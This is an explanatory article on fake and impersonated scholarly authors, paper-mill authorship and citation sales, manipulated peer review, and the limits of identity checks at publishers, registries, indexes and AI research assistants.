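# Fake Scholarly Identities and How AI Research Assistants Can Verify Authors and Affiliations

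## What is a synthetic scholarly identity?

Nature's *How to spot fake scientists and stop them from publishing papers* describes 26 authors and reviewers invented by a paper mill. One of them, Beatriz Ychussie, appeared in the mathematical literature as a researcher at Roskilde University in Denmark, with four papers in 2015 and 2016, and also reviewed for reputable journals.

A synthetic scholarly identity is an author, reviewer or editor profile that corresponds to no real person, or that uses a real person's name or record without consent. Many come from paper mills, businesses that produce fake or low-quality papers and sell authorship, citations or favourable reviews. (Popular Science's *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature* traces the term to the "term-paper mills" that write coursework for students.) Others come from individual researchers who stand to gain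 from them, and lately from automated pipelines that generate a paper and its author together. An author's name and institution are among the first things people look at when deciding how far to trust a paper. AI research assistants, which use language models to search, rank and summarise scholarly literature, repeat these details to their users.

The checks on Ychussie established that her listed affiliation was false, but not that she did not exist. When *Fixed Point Theory and Applications* retracted one of her papers, its editors wrote in the *Retraction Note* (2020) that the article overlapped heavily with other people's work, that it showed signs of manipulated peer review, and that Roskilde University had confirmed she was not affiliated with it. Her contact address was a Gmail account, and neither listed author answered the editors. *Filomat*'s *Retraction Notice* (2020) for another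 of her papers reports the same answer from Roskilde. A university can check its own staff lists, but it cannot rule out a Beatriz Ychussie somewhere else. Kersjes, in *Paper Mill Use of Fake Personas to Manipulate the Peer Review Process*, describes how the publisher Springer Nature identified all 26 members of the network by asking the institutions they had listed. The conclusion that a person does not exist is therefore usually inferred from a false affiliation, a free e-mail address and a failure to reply.

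### Six cases

The phrase "fake author" covers several situations that call for different checks.

Ychussie is an invented person, and Elara Voss seems to be another. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *The Ghost Couple* that OpenAI's GPT models often give the name Elara Voss to fictional characters. They then found the same name on a paper in a predatory journal (one that charges authors fees and does little real reviewing), with a fabricated affiliation to the Max Planck research institutes in Germany. They concede that some of the names they studied may also belong to real researchers.

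An impersonated author is a real person who had no part in the work. Alan Said, a professor of computer science at the University of Gothenburg, learned from a Google Scholar notification that a paper he had not written had appeared under his name in the *American International Journal of Research and Innovation*. Asaf (2026), in *"AI Slop" Papers Published Under Prominent Academics' Names*, reports that a sister journal had published dozens of papers under the names of well-known academics, including Fei-Fei Li and Stuart Russell. The journals themselves seem to be at fault in that case, but journals can also be deceived. According to The Scientist's *Impersonation Scandals Shake Academic Publishing*, somebody used a false e-mail address to submit a paper to *Results in Engineering* as Mohamed Shaaban, an electrical engineer in Taiwan. The journal retracted the paper after his university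 confirmed that he was not involved.

A real person may also claim a false affiliation, as when a chemist adds to her byline a second university where she has never held a post. Universities have reason to welcome this, because rankings count researchers by the institution they name. SciTechDaily's *Global Study Exposes Massive Fraud in Mathematics Publishing* repeats a 2019 example in which the data company Clarivate reported that the university with the most "world-class" mathematics researchers was one in Taiwan with no mathematics programme. Such a count can arise without false affiliations, but it suggests how much a university can benefit from being listed as one.

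Sometimes the institution itself is invented. Brzozowski and Chung describe a website, thoughtforge.me, with a "faculty" of three scholars who exist nowhere else. In one of the portraits, a quill floats above the desk, a typical image-generator error. A second site, presented as a clinic, used stock photos for its staff. An invented institution can also have its own e-mail domain, in which case a confirmation link sent to a "university" address will work.

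In authorship for sale, the person's identity and affiliation are real, but the claim of authorship is false. For example, a lecturer might pay a broker to be listed as third author on a finished manuscript she did no work on, then sign in to the journal with her own university account.

Finally, an openly disclosed AI author is a language model that the byline identifies as one. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, says an AI cannot be an author, so such a byline breaks a rule, but it does not mislead anybody.

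| Case | Deceives about | What could expose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented person | Who someone is | Proof of identity; a question to the claimed institution |
| Impersonated real person | Who someone is | A message to the real person, at an address found independently |
| Real person, false affiliation | Who someone is (where they belong) | A question to the institution |
| Invented institution | Who someone is (where they belong) | A search for the organisation itself |
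| Authorship for sale | What someone did | Evidence of the sale, or of who did the work |
| Disclosed AI author | Neither | Nothing to expose |

Strictly speaking, a synthetic identity is an invented or impersonated person, though it often includes false affiliations. Identity checks can detect deception about who someone is, but only if they test the particular claim that is false. A passport could confirm a chemist's name, for example, but not her affiliation with a second university.

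*Trusted Identity in Academic Publishing* (2024), from the publishers' association STM, similarly distinguishes trust that a real person controls an account from trust in what that person claims. It compares this to a bank, where a PIN shows that you own the account and your credit history shows how you have behaved. STM prefers a verified person with no track record to an impressive record that nobody can tie to a person, because a verified person can at least be held to account. Identity checks therefore have some indirect value against bought authorship. They will not detect the sale, but if it comes to light, the journal will know whom to pursue.

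STM asked publishers which methods of deception they had met in past fraud cases. The survey invited educated guesses, and twelve publishers replied. In their answers, the most common method was a fake, non-institutional e-mail address, followed by a dishonest person using their own address, which no identity check would stop.

An honest pseudonym can look like a synthetic identity, but it is different. Retraction Watch's *May the sting be with you* (2017) covers a prank on several journals that the blogger Neuroskeptic announced that year. Everybody knows that "Neuroskeptic" is a pen name, and a real person answers for what appears under it. A harder example is the researcher who tested a predatory journal with an absurd AI-generated article by "Pascual Chiago". The Scientist's *Pregnancy Cravings for Prime Numbers* is his account of the test. He deceived the journal for a while, but he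 wrote from his official university account, gained nothing from the publication and then admitted what he had done. Unlike in a paper mill, an identifiable person stood behind the name, and readers learned who it was.

The other is a reference to a paper that does not exist. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) reports that Anastasia Christou and Steve Lambert, the editors of a higher education journal, published an editorial on academic freedom in May 2026 that contained several fake references. Unlike the two editors, Ychussie was not a real person, but her papers existed, with titles, page numbers and working links. A tool that checks whether each citation leads to a real document will catch the editorial's fake references but miss Ychussie.

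### From the submission form to the reader

Ychussie's paper listed a name followed by "Mathematics Institute, Roskilde University", and we can follow a claim like this through today's system.

A synthetic scholarly identity begins in a submission form, where one author enters the names and affiliations of everyone on the paper. The form may have a field for an ORCID iD, a 16-character identifier that a researcher registers with the non-profit organisation ORCID and controls. It may also offer a list of institutions from the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a free registry that gives each research organisation a persistent identifier. Neither necessarily prevents someone from entering an invented affiliation. The guide *ROR for Repositories* advises repository managers never to require a ROR ID and to allow free text instead, so the form can accept organisations missing from the list,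 including ones that don't exist.

The submission platform, the co-authors and the named university could all check the claim at this point. The platform usually checks only that an e-mail address works, if it checks anything. STM wrote in 2024 that most publishers ask for little more, and Lloyd (2026), in *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers*, found relatively little change by April 2026. He points out that clicking a confirmation link proves only that someone controls the inbox. Co-authors are checked even less, since the system has only the details the submitting author typed for them.

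A better check can be as simple as emailing the author's institutional address. Somebody submitted a paper to an economics conference in Moldova under the name of Ariel Karlinsky, a doctoral student in Jerusalem, from an address that looked like his. Karlinsky found out because the organisers happened to send their acceptance to the university address printed in the paper. Shaaban also learned through his institutional address of a paper published under his name, but only after it was in print.

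The publisher can check next by asking the university whether it employs the person, which is how the Ychussie network was exposed. But publishers tend to ask late. The paper in *Fixed Point Theory and Applications* appeared in 2015 and was retracted in 2020. STM calls such case-by-case inquiries costly, and a publisher has little reason to make one while nothing looks wrong.

When a publisher releases a document, it registers a DOI, which is a persistent identifier, and deposits metadata, including the authors' names. Two agencies handle most scholarly DOIs: Crossref, whose members are largely publishers, and DataCite, which many data and document repositories use. A DOI shows that somebody registered a record, not that the content is sound or that the authors exist. Crossref could query a doubtful name, but it explains in *About the Metadata quality improvements category* that its members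 supply all the metadata and that it does not correct any of it. Members may register affiliations as free text, although Crossref encourages ROR IDs. DataCite's six required fields include the creator's name but not the affiliation. In its *DOI Registration Policy*, DataCite expects the registering organisation to take responsibility for the content.

Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records on Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, from two journals that have no publisher and no entry in Crossref. Every record had a valid DataCite DOI. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, a name that Anthropic's Claude models often give to fictional experts. The uploader had entered publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but DataCite's servers record the true registration date, which was March or April 2026 for 99% of the records. Both dates are public, so anyone could have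 compared them.

Crossref's draft *Member Practices* would require publishers to ensure that authors and editors are real people who made a genuine contribution, and would forbid the sale of authorship. Publishers would still be responsible for the checking. Crossref already receives complaints that an author does not exist or had nothing to do with the work, and it passes them on to the publisher. Under the draft, it would expect a retraction when a listed author writes credibly from an institutional address to disown a paper. The consultation ran from August to October 2026, and Crossref (2026) planned to publish the final version in December.

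The claim then passes from the agencies to scholarly indexes, databases such as OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar that gather records of papers and group them by author. They and many other services draw on open metadata; Crossref alone answers more than two billion automated requests a month. An index is well placed to detect a mismatch because it also holds the author's other papers. Even so, Google Scholar sent Said an alert for a paper he had never seen, and Semantic Scholar has an author page for Elara Voss. A DOI makes a fake paper available to indexes but doesn't guarantee that they will include it. As of May 2026, Semantic Scholar had picked up none of the 1,655 Zenodo records.

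An AI research assistant that searches an index receives the claimed name and affiliation as text fields, next to a title and an abstract. These fields look the same whether or not anyone has checked them with Roskilde University. The assistant could look up the registration date, search the university's website for the person, or follow an ORCID iD if the record has one. Usually it just repeats the fields, stating as fact that a mathematician at Roskilde University found a certain result.

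The reader could still write to the university, but is not going to do so for every paper in a report that cites sixty.

### The verification burden

The verification burden is the time, money and risk of error involved in checking claims about authors and affiliations, and who bears them. At present, the person who makes a false claim bears very little of this burden. Lloyd notes that a new Gmail address and a script that answers messages sent to it cost essentially nothing.

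Misusing people's names can do them considerable harm. When Said complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address, it told him that the article was gone. The article was still online under somebody else's name, and two days later it carried a third name. Shaaban got his retraction, but Elsevier, which publishes *Results in Engineering*, told reporters that it does not take an author's name off a published article, or remove an article solely because somebody added an author without consent. Shaaban expects the retraction to keep causing him trouble, because people who want to use it against him will not look into the reasons for it.

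More checking at the start would shift some of this burden to publishers and some to honest authors. Many researchers have no institutional e-mail address or work outside any institution, and a rule that stops an invented mathematician with a Gmail account will also stop them unless they have another way to prove who they are. Crossref faces a similar problem with publishers. It explains in *ISR part four* that it deliberately keeps barriers to membership low to capture as much of the scholarly record as possible. Competition makes it harder for any one journal to add checks first, and STM warns that some authors would take their papers to whichever journal has the fewest.

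## What do paper mills sell, and whose names appear on the papers?

Paper mills mainly sell places in a paper's author list. Buyers want the publication on their CVs, so their own names have to appear on the paper. Invented authors are more useful to a mill that sells something else, such as citations or favourable reviews.

### How a sale works

In August 2026, an agency called Springer Journals Online e-mailed the computer scientist Richard Fateman, offering him co-authorship of articles bound for prestigious journals. The agency is not the publisher Springer, according to Retraction Watch's *A company named Springer that isn’t the publisher is offering authorship* (2026). Retraction Watch's *‘Springer’ agency website offering authorship for sale goes down* (2026) reports that the agency's website went offline four days after the first story appeared.

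Mills also find customers through promotional seminars at universities and through WhatsApp and Telegram groups. In *« Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés »* (Berroir, 2026), Yagmur Ozturk, who studies paper mills, says some run websites much like those for holiday rentals, where the customer picks a conference date and sees which papers are available. Mills rarely disguise what they sell. Some give discounts on bundles of papers, run promotions on national holidays and send customers season's greetings.

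The process starts with a manuscript, or at least a title. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026), a study of mill advertising, points out that mills often model their topics on published articles or copy them outright. Ozturk says the finished papers look serious at first glance but have generic content, off-topic examples and graphs that convey nothing.

Next the mill advertises the author positions. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021) describes the listings of a Russian company called International Publisher. Nearly every offer listed the paper's topic, the number of positions for sale, the price, the submission deadline and a rough publication date, along with the journal's field, region and ranking. The company disclosed the journal's title only after payment. By March 2022 the company claimed on its website to have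 sold 5,961 positions.

Buyers can join before or after the manuscript goes to a journal. Wise and Magazinov (2022) describe networks that submit a paper first and sell the co-author positions afterwards, so the author list has to change after submission. The mill may submit the paper itself. Abalkina and Kleiner report in *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges* that Tanu.pro, one of Europe's largest mills, creates special e-mail addresses to submit papers.

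The paper then has to be accepted by a journal or conference. A mill can submit it to ordinary peer review, supply reviewers who don't exist, or pay an insider. Richardson, Hong and Abalkina cite a 2024 investigation in which an editor had been offered $3,000 for every paper accepted from one mill.

Daily Baltic's *Paper mills offered research paper authorship for up to $800* (2026) describes how journalists at Novaator, the science desk of the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, posed as a customer in 2026. They found seven sellers through advertisements in Facebook groups with names like "Free Scopus publication and research help". (Scopus is a commercial index of journals and conferences.) They messaged each seller on WhatsApp as John Robert Steezy, an invented computer scientist, and asked about buying authorship. Five replied within half an hour. The most expensive offer was $800, for a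 paper due to appear in the *Journal of Intelligent Decision Making and Information Science*. The experiment shows how quickly a stranger can get a quote, but the article mentions no payment, so it is unclear whether the sellers would have delivered.

### What a place costs

Richardson, Hong and Abalkina built BuyTheBy from 18,710 advertisements that seven mills posted between March 2020 and April 2026. Three of the mills, apparently based in India, Iraq and Uzbekistan, advertised in public Telegram channels, and the researchers exported the message history. The other four, in Latvia, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, advertised on their own websites. The researchers archived these sites, most of them on several dates. They extracted the titles, positions and prices, partly by hand, and converted the prices to US dollars at historical exchange rates. Of the advertisements, 15,839 included prices.

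The Russian company added 17,763 fake contracts to its website after learning that researchers were monitoring it. The researchers could filter these out because they were priced at zero and had no working purchase button.

| Position on an article | Priced positions | Median price | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First author | 4,206 | $788 | $57 | $5,631 |
| Second | 4,376 | $676 | $54 | $5,068 |
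| Third | 4,397 | $570 | $48 | $4,505 |
| Fourth | 2,995 | $560 | $42 | $3,379 |
| Fifth | 1,618 | $420 | $36 | $1,800 |

At the median price for each position, a paper with five authors would bring in about $3,000. But these are asking prices, and the dataset does not show how many people paid them. It is also not a representative sample of the market, because the researchers chose sources that were easy to process, left out advertisements posted as images or videos, and covered only a few countries. The Russian company alone accounts for 12,915 of the advertisements and nearly half of the priced positions, so the overall medians lean towards its prices. Prices vary widely between countries, probably because customers' incomes do. They can also change quickly. The Indian mill's going rate for a place on one kind of conference paper rose twice in one month.

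The advertisements suggest that buyers care more about where a paper will be indexed than about which journal publishes it. About 12,000 of them mention Scopus and about 5,000 mention its competitor, Web of Science. Four of the seven mills never name the journal. A phrase like "Scopus Q1", meaning a journal in the top quarter of its field, is evidently enough, which makes sense if the buyer's university gives credit only for papers in indexed journals. The other three mills usually name the journal. Elsevier appears in 112 advertisements, the engineering association IEEE in 101 and Springer Nature in 86, though an advertisement doesn't show that the publisher accepted the paper.

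Some mills sell more than authorship of papers. The Indian mill also offered authorship of textbooks, places as an inventor on patents, and a "national" award. Research Information's *Paper mills expose global market for authorship fraud, Nature analysis finds* reports that Reese Richardson, one of the BuyTheBy researchers, described mills to *Nature* as businesses in "the market for reputation manipulation".

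### How many advertised papers are published

BuyTheBy does not link the advertisements to published papers. *Nature*'s journalists tried to match more than 600 of the advertisements, covering around 400 articles, and found 53 published papers with matching titles. Research Information reports that journals had retracted only five of the 53.

*Opening Pandora's box* (Abalkina, Kunešová and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, of IEEE's conference proceedings. The researchers collected publication offers from more than 200 social media channels and used semi-automated methods to find IEEE papers that matched the advertised titles, with people helping to assess the matches. The first version, in April 2026, reported 1,720 papers in 286 proceedings. The revised version reports 2,062 in 366, and such papers make up 23.51% of everything published at the worst-affected conference. Ozturk,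 one of the researchers, told Berroir that the team had expected to find about a hundred offers, half of them leading to publication.

The revised figure means that nearly half of the 4,407 advertised titles later appeared in print. *数百条通过广告购买的论文最终刊发* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s report on the study, describes a Facebook advertisement for a paper on managing soil fertility with online technology, at $64 for fifth author and $87 for first. The matched papers are a small share of the roughly 300,000 conference papers IEEE publishes each year, but they made up more than a tenth of the output of conferences with at least 25 of them, and more than a fifth at three conferences.

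Far more titles matched than in *Nature*'s check, probably in part because some mills advertise conference papers as already accepted, so publication is nearly certain by the time anyone buys a place. Mills also change titles and texts after advertising them, to protect their clients, and papers often appear somewhere other than the advertised venue. Both checks will miss such papers. The IEEE researchers also searched only for offers in English, and think they missed many because mills delete advertisements after a few weeks or months.

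A match shows that somebody offered places on a paper with that title before it appeared, but not which authors paid. One author may have written the paper and sold places on it, or may have had nothing to do with the sale. The published papers have other oddities. Ozturk says that their authors typically come from different institutions or countries and have never worked together on anything else. At some IEEE conferences, up to 73% of all papers had exactly six authors. Anna Abalkina, who led the study, suspects that IEEE's web pages discourage longer author lists, which would make a seventh place hard to sell.

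Conferences are an easy target because IEEE often leaves them to outside organisers, who handle submissions and peer review. IEEE receives the papers only when they are ready for publication. IEEE can inspect the peer review but usually does so only after a problem arises.

By August 2026, IEEE had retracted 66 of the 2,062 papers. A person or program checking the other 1,996 for retractions at that point would have found none. *Отзыв века* (2026), in the Russian magazine Наука и жизнь, reports that IEEE removed 1,417 papers from its website in October after an independent analysis linked them to paper mills. The papers came from 109 conferences, 95 of which took place in India.

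### Brokers and growth

Some businesses specialise in getting papers accepted. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a Northwestern University study, calls them brokers because they connect the producers of fraudulent papers with journals that will publish them. Its main example is the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), whose website lists journals in which it can guarantee publication. Archived copies of the site list 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024, with 188 different journals over the whole period.

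ARDA's list kept changing as indexes dropped the journals on it. Scopus later removed 13 (33%) of the 39 Scopus-indexed journals that ARDA listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all Scopus journals active that year. In May 2021 ARDA took a group of removed journals off its site and later replaced them with new ones. The Northwestern researchers call this "journal hopping". Because of it, even an accurate blacklist of journals will always be somewhat out of date.

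Many papers in these journals had little to do with the journal's subject. For example, a journal about HIV/AIDS care published an article on roasting hazelnuts. In the five journals the researchers examined in full, between 34% and 98.7% of the articles were out of scope. A reader or a tool could notice such a mismatch without knowing anything about the authors.

The same study found signs that some editors were cooperating. *PLOS ONE*, a large open-access journal, names the editor who handled each paper, so the researchers could test whether any of its 18,329 editors had accepted papers that were later retracted, or criticised on the discussion site PubPeer, more often than chance would explain. They also looked for authors whose papers went unusually often to those editors. They flagged 45 people in all, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its retracted ones. The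 journal had also retracted papers written by 25 of the 45. This pattern doesn't prove that any particular editor took money, but carelessness alone doesn't easily explain it, because a group of them sent most of their own submissions to one another.

Duplicated images are a third piece of evidence. The researchers linked 2,213 papers through shared images and found that papers in the same cluster tended to appear around the same time and with the same publishers. We would expect this if mills produce papers in batches and place each batch where they have a cooperative contact. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of these papers, even though a reused image implies that the work did not happen as described.

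Suspected mill papers double every 1.5 years, while the literature as a whole doubles every 15, according to daily.dev's summary of the study, *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient*. These figures rely on reported fraud, so they probably understate the amount, as the researchers say in Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025). Some of the growth could come from more people looking for fraud, although ARDA's expanding list suggests that the business has grown too.

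### When the product is citations

Citations are also for sale. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024) describes how researchers posed as a fictional author and bought 50 citations from a citation-boosting service. The buyer in such a deal is the person whose work gets cited, and their name only needs to appear in the reference list. The citing paper still needs authors, but they don't pay for authorship as part of the deal.

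Invented authors suit paper mills because they cost nothing and can't confess or complain. Using a real person's name without permission is riskier for the seller because that person may get a Google Scholar alert, as Alan Said did.

In February 2026 *Chemical & Engineering News* reported that Abalkina had identified roughly 20 chemistry papers that had invented authors and served to deliver citations. She had already alerted the blog For Better Science to papers by non-existent Ukrainian authors. The blog's *Schneider Shorts* (2025) describes one of those papers, which lists three authors, as "a massive citation delivery vehicle".

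Preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, have the same problem. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* reports that a group of researchers found a series of articles plagiarised from real ones and attributed to people who do not exist. The articles read as though ChatGPT had rephrased the originals. The group did not understand why a fake author would need publications until they saw that the references seemed designed to raise certain people's citation counts. The researchers who gained most denied any involvement, and it is unclear who uploaded the articles. Their denials may be true, because suspicious citations don't show that the person cited ordered them.

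### What an identity check would catch

A perfect identity check would stop the invented chemists, so the citation sellers would have to find real people willing to put their names on the papers. It would still pass anyone who bought authorship under their own name, because only their claim to have helped with the research is false.

The names on sold papers are probably mostly real, though nobody has contacted all of the more than 7,500 researchers, from over 2,000 institutions, who appear on the IEEE papers. The main reason to think so is what buyers stand to gain, and the IEEE data fit it. Of the matched papers, 22% had a co-author at one particular Indian university, where doctoral students have to publish to graduate. Buying a publication helps a student meet that requirement only if it carries the student's own name. Richardson, Hong and colleagues also cite a survey of medical residents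 in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, having others write papers for them, or writing papers for others. The share who had bought an authorship is presumably lower, because the question covered several practices.

Retraction records are little help in finding these people. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology, compiled nearly 15,000 retraction records centred on computer science and found that fewer than 2% involved direct authorship misconduct. He does not conclude that sales are rare. Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026) explains that publishers can usually document only what they can prove, and a sale takes place in private conversations that leave no clear trace in the paper.

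The best evidence that authorship was sold is the advertisement, if somebody saved it before it was taken down. Otherwise, a journal has to rely on weaker signs, such as names added after submission or co-authors with no history of working together. Honest papers can show these signs too, because a collaborator may join late to run an extra experiment, or researchers may be working together for the first time.

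## How do invented people become peer reviewers?

A paper mill that sells authorship of a manuscript can usually collect its fee only if a journal accepts the paper. For that reason, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) warns in a flowchart for editors that sales of authorship are likely to come with manipulated peer review, the process in which researchers advise an editor on whether to publish a paper. The surest way for authors to get a favorable review is to write it themselves, and many journals made this easy by letting authors suggest their reviewers.

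### Reviewers chosen by the author

Editors ask authors to suggest reviewers because busy researchers often decline and an editor may know few people in a narrow specialism. Scientific American's *Scams Prompt Attempt to Plug Holes in Scientific Publishing System*, a 2014 account of the first big cases, quotes a biochemist who said that most journals she submitted to asked for at least five names. The author supplies an e-mail address with each name, and the journal's software sends the invitation there. In ScholarOne, a system that several large publishers used, whoever opened that message could sign in under the name the author had given, without any further check. An author who controlled the address could therefore review their own paper.

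Hyung-In Moon, a medicinal-plant researcher in South Korea, suggested a mixture of real and made-up scientists as reviewers for his papers, often with addresses that led to himself or his colleagues. The reviews were mostly favourable and unremarkable, but they often arrived within 24 hours, which made one journal's editor suspicious. Moon admitted in 2012 that he had written many of them, and his confession led to 28 retractions.

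Another editor, who later asked COPE for advice, caught a similar scheme. An author had suggested two reviewers and given Gmail addresses for both. The editor found other addresses for them and wrote to those. When one declined, the editor sent the same request to the Gmail address in that person's name and received a review within hours. A phone call to the real researcher confirmed that someone else had written it.

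In a case that COPE discussed in 2012, all three reviewers of a manuscript recommended accepting it. An editor checked their credentials, could not find a publication by any of them, and concluded that they did not exist. The publisher later found that a reviewer's IP address, which identifies an internet connection, matched the author's. COPE's members advised, among other things, asking every suggested reviewer for an institutional e-mail address as well as a webmail one, and writing to both.

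The largest early case was at the *Journal of Vibration and Control*. An author told its editor that two supposed reviewers had emailed him from Gmail accounts. Real reviewers don't normally contact authors directly. The publisher, SAGE, spent 14 months investigating, with about 20 staff involved, and found 130 suspicious accounts. It retracted 60 papers. For most of them, the journal had used only reviewers the authors nominated.

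By the end of 2014, fake peer review had become a commercial service. COPE announced that December that agencies were giving authors fabricated contact details for reviewers and then writing the reviews themselves. Some of the reviewer accounts used the names of seemingly real researchers, and others appeared to be fictitious. BioMed Central's *Inappropriate manipulation of peer review* (2015) reports that the publisher uncovered repeated attempts at this in November 2014. The publisher retracted 43 papers from at least 13 journals in March 2015. According to the retraction notices quoted in Grant's *Mass Retraction*, "a third party" had supplied the reviewers' details.

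Springer followed in August, retracting 64 papers from ten journals. Vence, in *Another Mass Retraction*, traces the investigation to one editor who noticed something odd about the reviewers that authors were suggesting. Retraction Watch's *64 more papers retracted for fake reviews, this time from Springer journals* (2015) put the total retracted for fake reviews at more than 230, or about 15% of all retractions since 2012.

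A fake reviewer does not prove that the authors cheated. COPE said it was unclear how much the agencies' customers knew. In one case, BioMed Central amended the retraction notice for a paper on prostate ultrasound after an investigation found that its authors were not responsible, according to Retraction Watch.

The trick still worked a decade later. In December 2024, *Science* reported that somebody had used the name of the ecotoxicologist Michael Bertram for dozens of fake reviews at the Elsevier journal *Science of the Total Environment*, according to a summary by Seadle, an information scientist in Berlin. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports that the same journal has retracted 45 articles by one researcher, and that his lists of suggested reviewers gave false e-mail addresses for three real scientists.

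### The Ychussie network

Moon's invented reviewers were disposable, but the paper mill behind Beatriz Ychussie built up its characters over several years. Kersjes, who works for Springer Nature, reconstructed how from the publisher's records. The mill, probably based in China, placed 55 articles in four of the publisher's mathematics journals, including *Fixed Point Theory and Applications*, between September 2013 and August 2020. All four journals asked authors to suggest reviewers. Once the claimed institutions had disowned all 26 personas, Kersjes mapped who had written, reviewed and cited what.

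The mill first got two personas published as co-authors. It could then suggest those two as reviewers for its next manuscripts, whose authors included new personas. Each time a journal accepted one of these papers, another invented mathematician gained a publication and became a more plausible reviewer. The mill's submissions rose from two in 2013 to a peak of twelve in 2016. Of the 26 personas, 13 became published authors and the rest appeared only as reviewers.

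The journals sent 68 review invitations to the 13 published personas, about 5.2 each, and 25 to the 13 unpublished ones, about 1.9 each. These 93 invitations covered 55 articles, an average of about 1.7 invitations to invented reviewers per article.

The gap between 5.2 and 1.9 may partly reflect editors' trust in a publication record. An editor who looks up a suggested reviewer and finds a paper in a Springer journal has less reason to worry than the editor in COPE's 2012 case, who found nothing. But the mill chose whom to suggest and may have put its published personas forward more often, and some of them had also been around for longer. Kersjes counted invitations, not suggestions, so his figures can't separate the editors' preferences from the mill's. They also don't show how many invitations led to a review.

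The personas also cited each other. Of the 55 papers, 48 (87%) cited at least two articles by other personas, which Kersjes takes as an attempt to make the personas look more established. An editor who checked a persona's record would have found both publications and citations.

Part of the network could be seen without access to the publisher's files. Working from outside, Smut Clyde (2020), in *Begger's test for Schrödingerean predator-prey system*, compiled a spreadsheet of more than 50 suspicious mathematics papers. Smut Clyde is a pseudonymous blogger who describes advanced mathematics as well outside his expertise, and he relied on clues that required little mathematics. Many of the papers shared long passages. Several used Schrödinger's name where it meant nothing, in terms like "Schrödingerean predator-prey system". A series of papers misspelled the names of the same two well-known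 authors, which suggests that somebody copied the errors from one paper to the next.

An outsider could also check some of the invented authors' details. One of Ychussie's papers acknowledged a grant from the US National Science Foundation that Smut Clyde could not trace. "Ben Rodrigo", supposedly at the University of Talca in Chile, claimed a grant that belonged to Rodrigo Ponce, a real mathematician at the same institute. "Hugo Roncalver" of the Technical University of Berlin had a Gmail address that spelled his surname "Goncalver".

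Most of the papers on the list had only authors in mainland China and no invented foreign co-author. Smut Clyde guesses that customers paid extra for an invented co-author abroad to make their work look international. Kersjes's data suggest that the mill also benefited, since it could later use the invented co-author as a reviewer.

Citation links are weaker evidence than copied text or false grants. One real paper on Smut Clyde's chart had received 11 citations, eight of them from suspected fakes. He thinks the mill may have reused a standard reference list, in which case the cited researchers did nothing wrong. He also says an honest author might cite a mill's papers because a corrupt reviewer demanded it.

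### Guest editors who invented their own reviewers

An editor who distrusts an author's suggestions can look for other reviewers, but that safeguard fails if the editor is part of the scheme. COPE describes an unnamed publisher that found three people acting as guest editors for three special issues (collections of articles on one theme) had used nine fake accounts to review manuscripts. Some papers had both real and fake reviewers, while others had only fake ones.

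Several submissions also listed the fake identities as authors, as the Ychussie mill did, presumably to make the papers more credible. The guest editors seem to have benefited through citations to their own work. A large proportion of the submissions cited it many times, and some of those citations appeared only during peer review.

The publisher decided to retract the two published articles that had fake co-authors. It also re-evaluated the articles that the fake accounts had reviewed and found that some were unsound, while others were sound enough to stay in the literature even though no real person had reviewed them. Readers of these articles might never learn that the reviewers were invented.

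The publisher also saw that the three had reviewed for other publishers, and asked COPE whether it should name them. COPE recommended caution, legal advice and a report to their institutions. It thought even confidential sharing of the names could be harmful, because the accused might not hear about the accusation for a long time and could not answer it. This caution protects people from false allegations, but another journal could then appoint the same guest editors without knowing about the case. Fucito, Koers and colleagues (2025), introducing a session for publishers, also list researchers who use fake identities to become guest editors among the current abuses.

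### Impersonators with university addresses

Large conferences can't rely on an editor's contacts, so many recruit reviewers through open online forms. Some AI conferences have grown nearly tenfold in ten years. They now receive tens of thousands of papers and have to assign a comparable number of reviewers within a few days. Shah, Bok and colleagues (2025) report in *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* that these conditions led to fake reviewers and meta-reviewers on OpenReview, a non-profit platform that manages reviewing for most of the leading AI conferences. Its staff found 94 fake profiles in investigations between February and April 2024 and in April 2025.

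These impostors generally used the names of real researchers. A dishonest author would sign up as a researcher with a suitable affiliation and publication record, using an e-mail address the author controlled. The organisers saw the record and accepted the reviewer as qualified. Conferences let reviewers say which papers they would like to review, and software matches papers to people with relevant expertise, so the impostor could try to get assigned to his own submission and praise it. Some impostors ran several profiles to improve their chances.

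All 94 profiles had a confirmed e-mail address. Of these addresses, 92 (98%) used the domain of a reputable university, and the other two used the ".edu" domain of an institution that no longer exists. The 2012 advice to ask for an institutional address would not have stopped any of these profiles.

A confirmed university address proves that somebody controls the inbox and had some way of getting an address there, but not that they are the person named in the address. Many universities let members and visitors create aliases, which are extra addresses that deliver to an existing inbox. In many of the 94 cases, the impostor or an accomplice had an alias that resembled the name of somebody else at the university. ORCID's verified e-mail domains have the same weakness because they also depend on a confirmed address.

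The 98% figure does not mean that university addresses are more suspicious than others, because platforms often check users with these addresses less strictly. ECCV's *How to Complete Your OpenReview Profile*, a guide for a 2026 computer vision conference, explains that OpenReview activates a new profile automatically if it has an institutional address, while other new profiles go through moderation that can take up to two weeks. If a similar rule applied in 2024, impostors with Gmail addresses would have had to get past a moderator, so fewer would have ended up among the 94.

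### Which checks would have worked

Shah and colleagues recommend checking that reviewers wrote the papers they claim. A platform could require a reviewer to use the e-mail address or account that submitted those papers, or to sign in with the ORCID iD attached to them. New researchers could instead ask an established researcher to vouch for them, who would face consequences if the newcomer turned out to be fake. The preprint server arXiv already asks new authors at unverified institutions for something similar.

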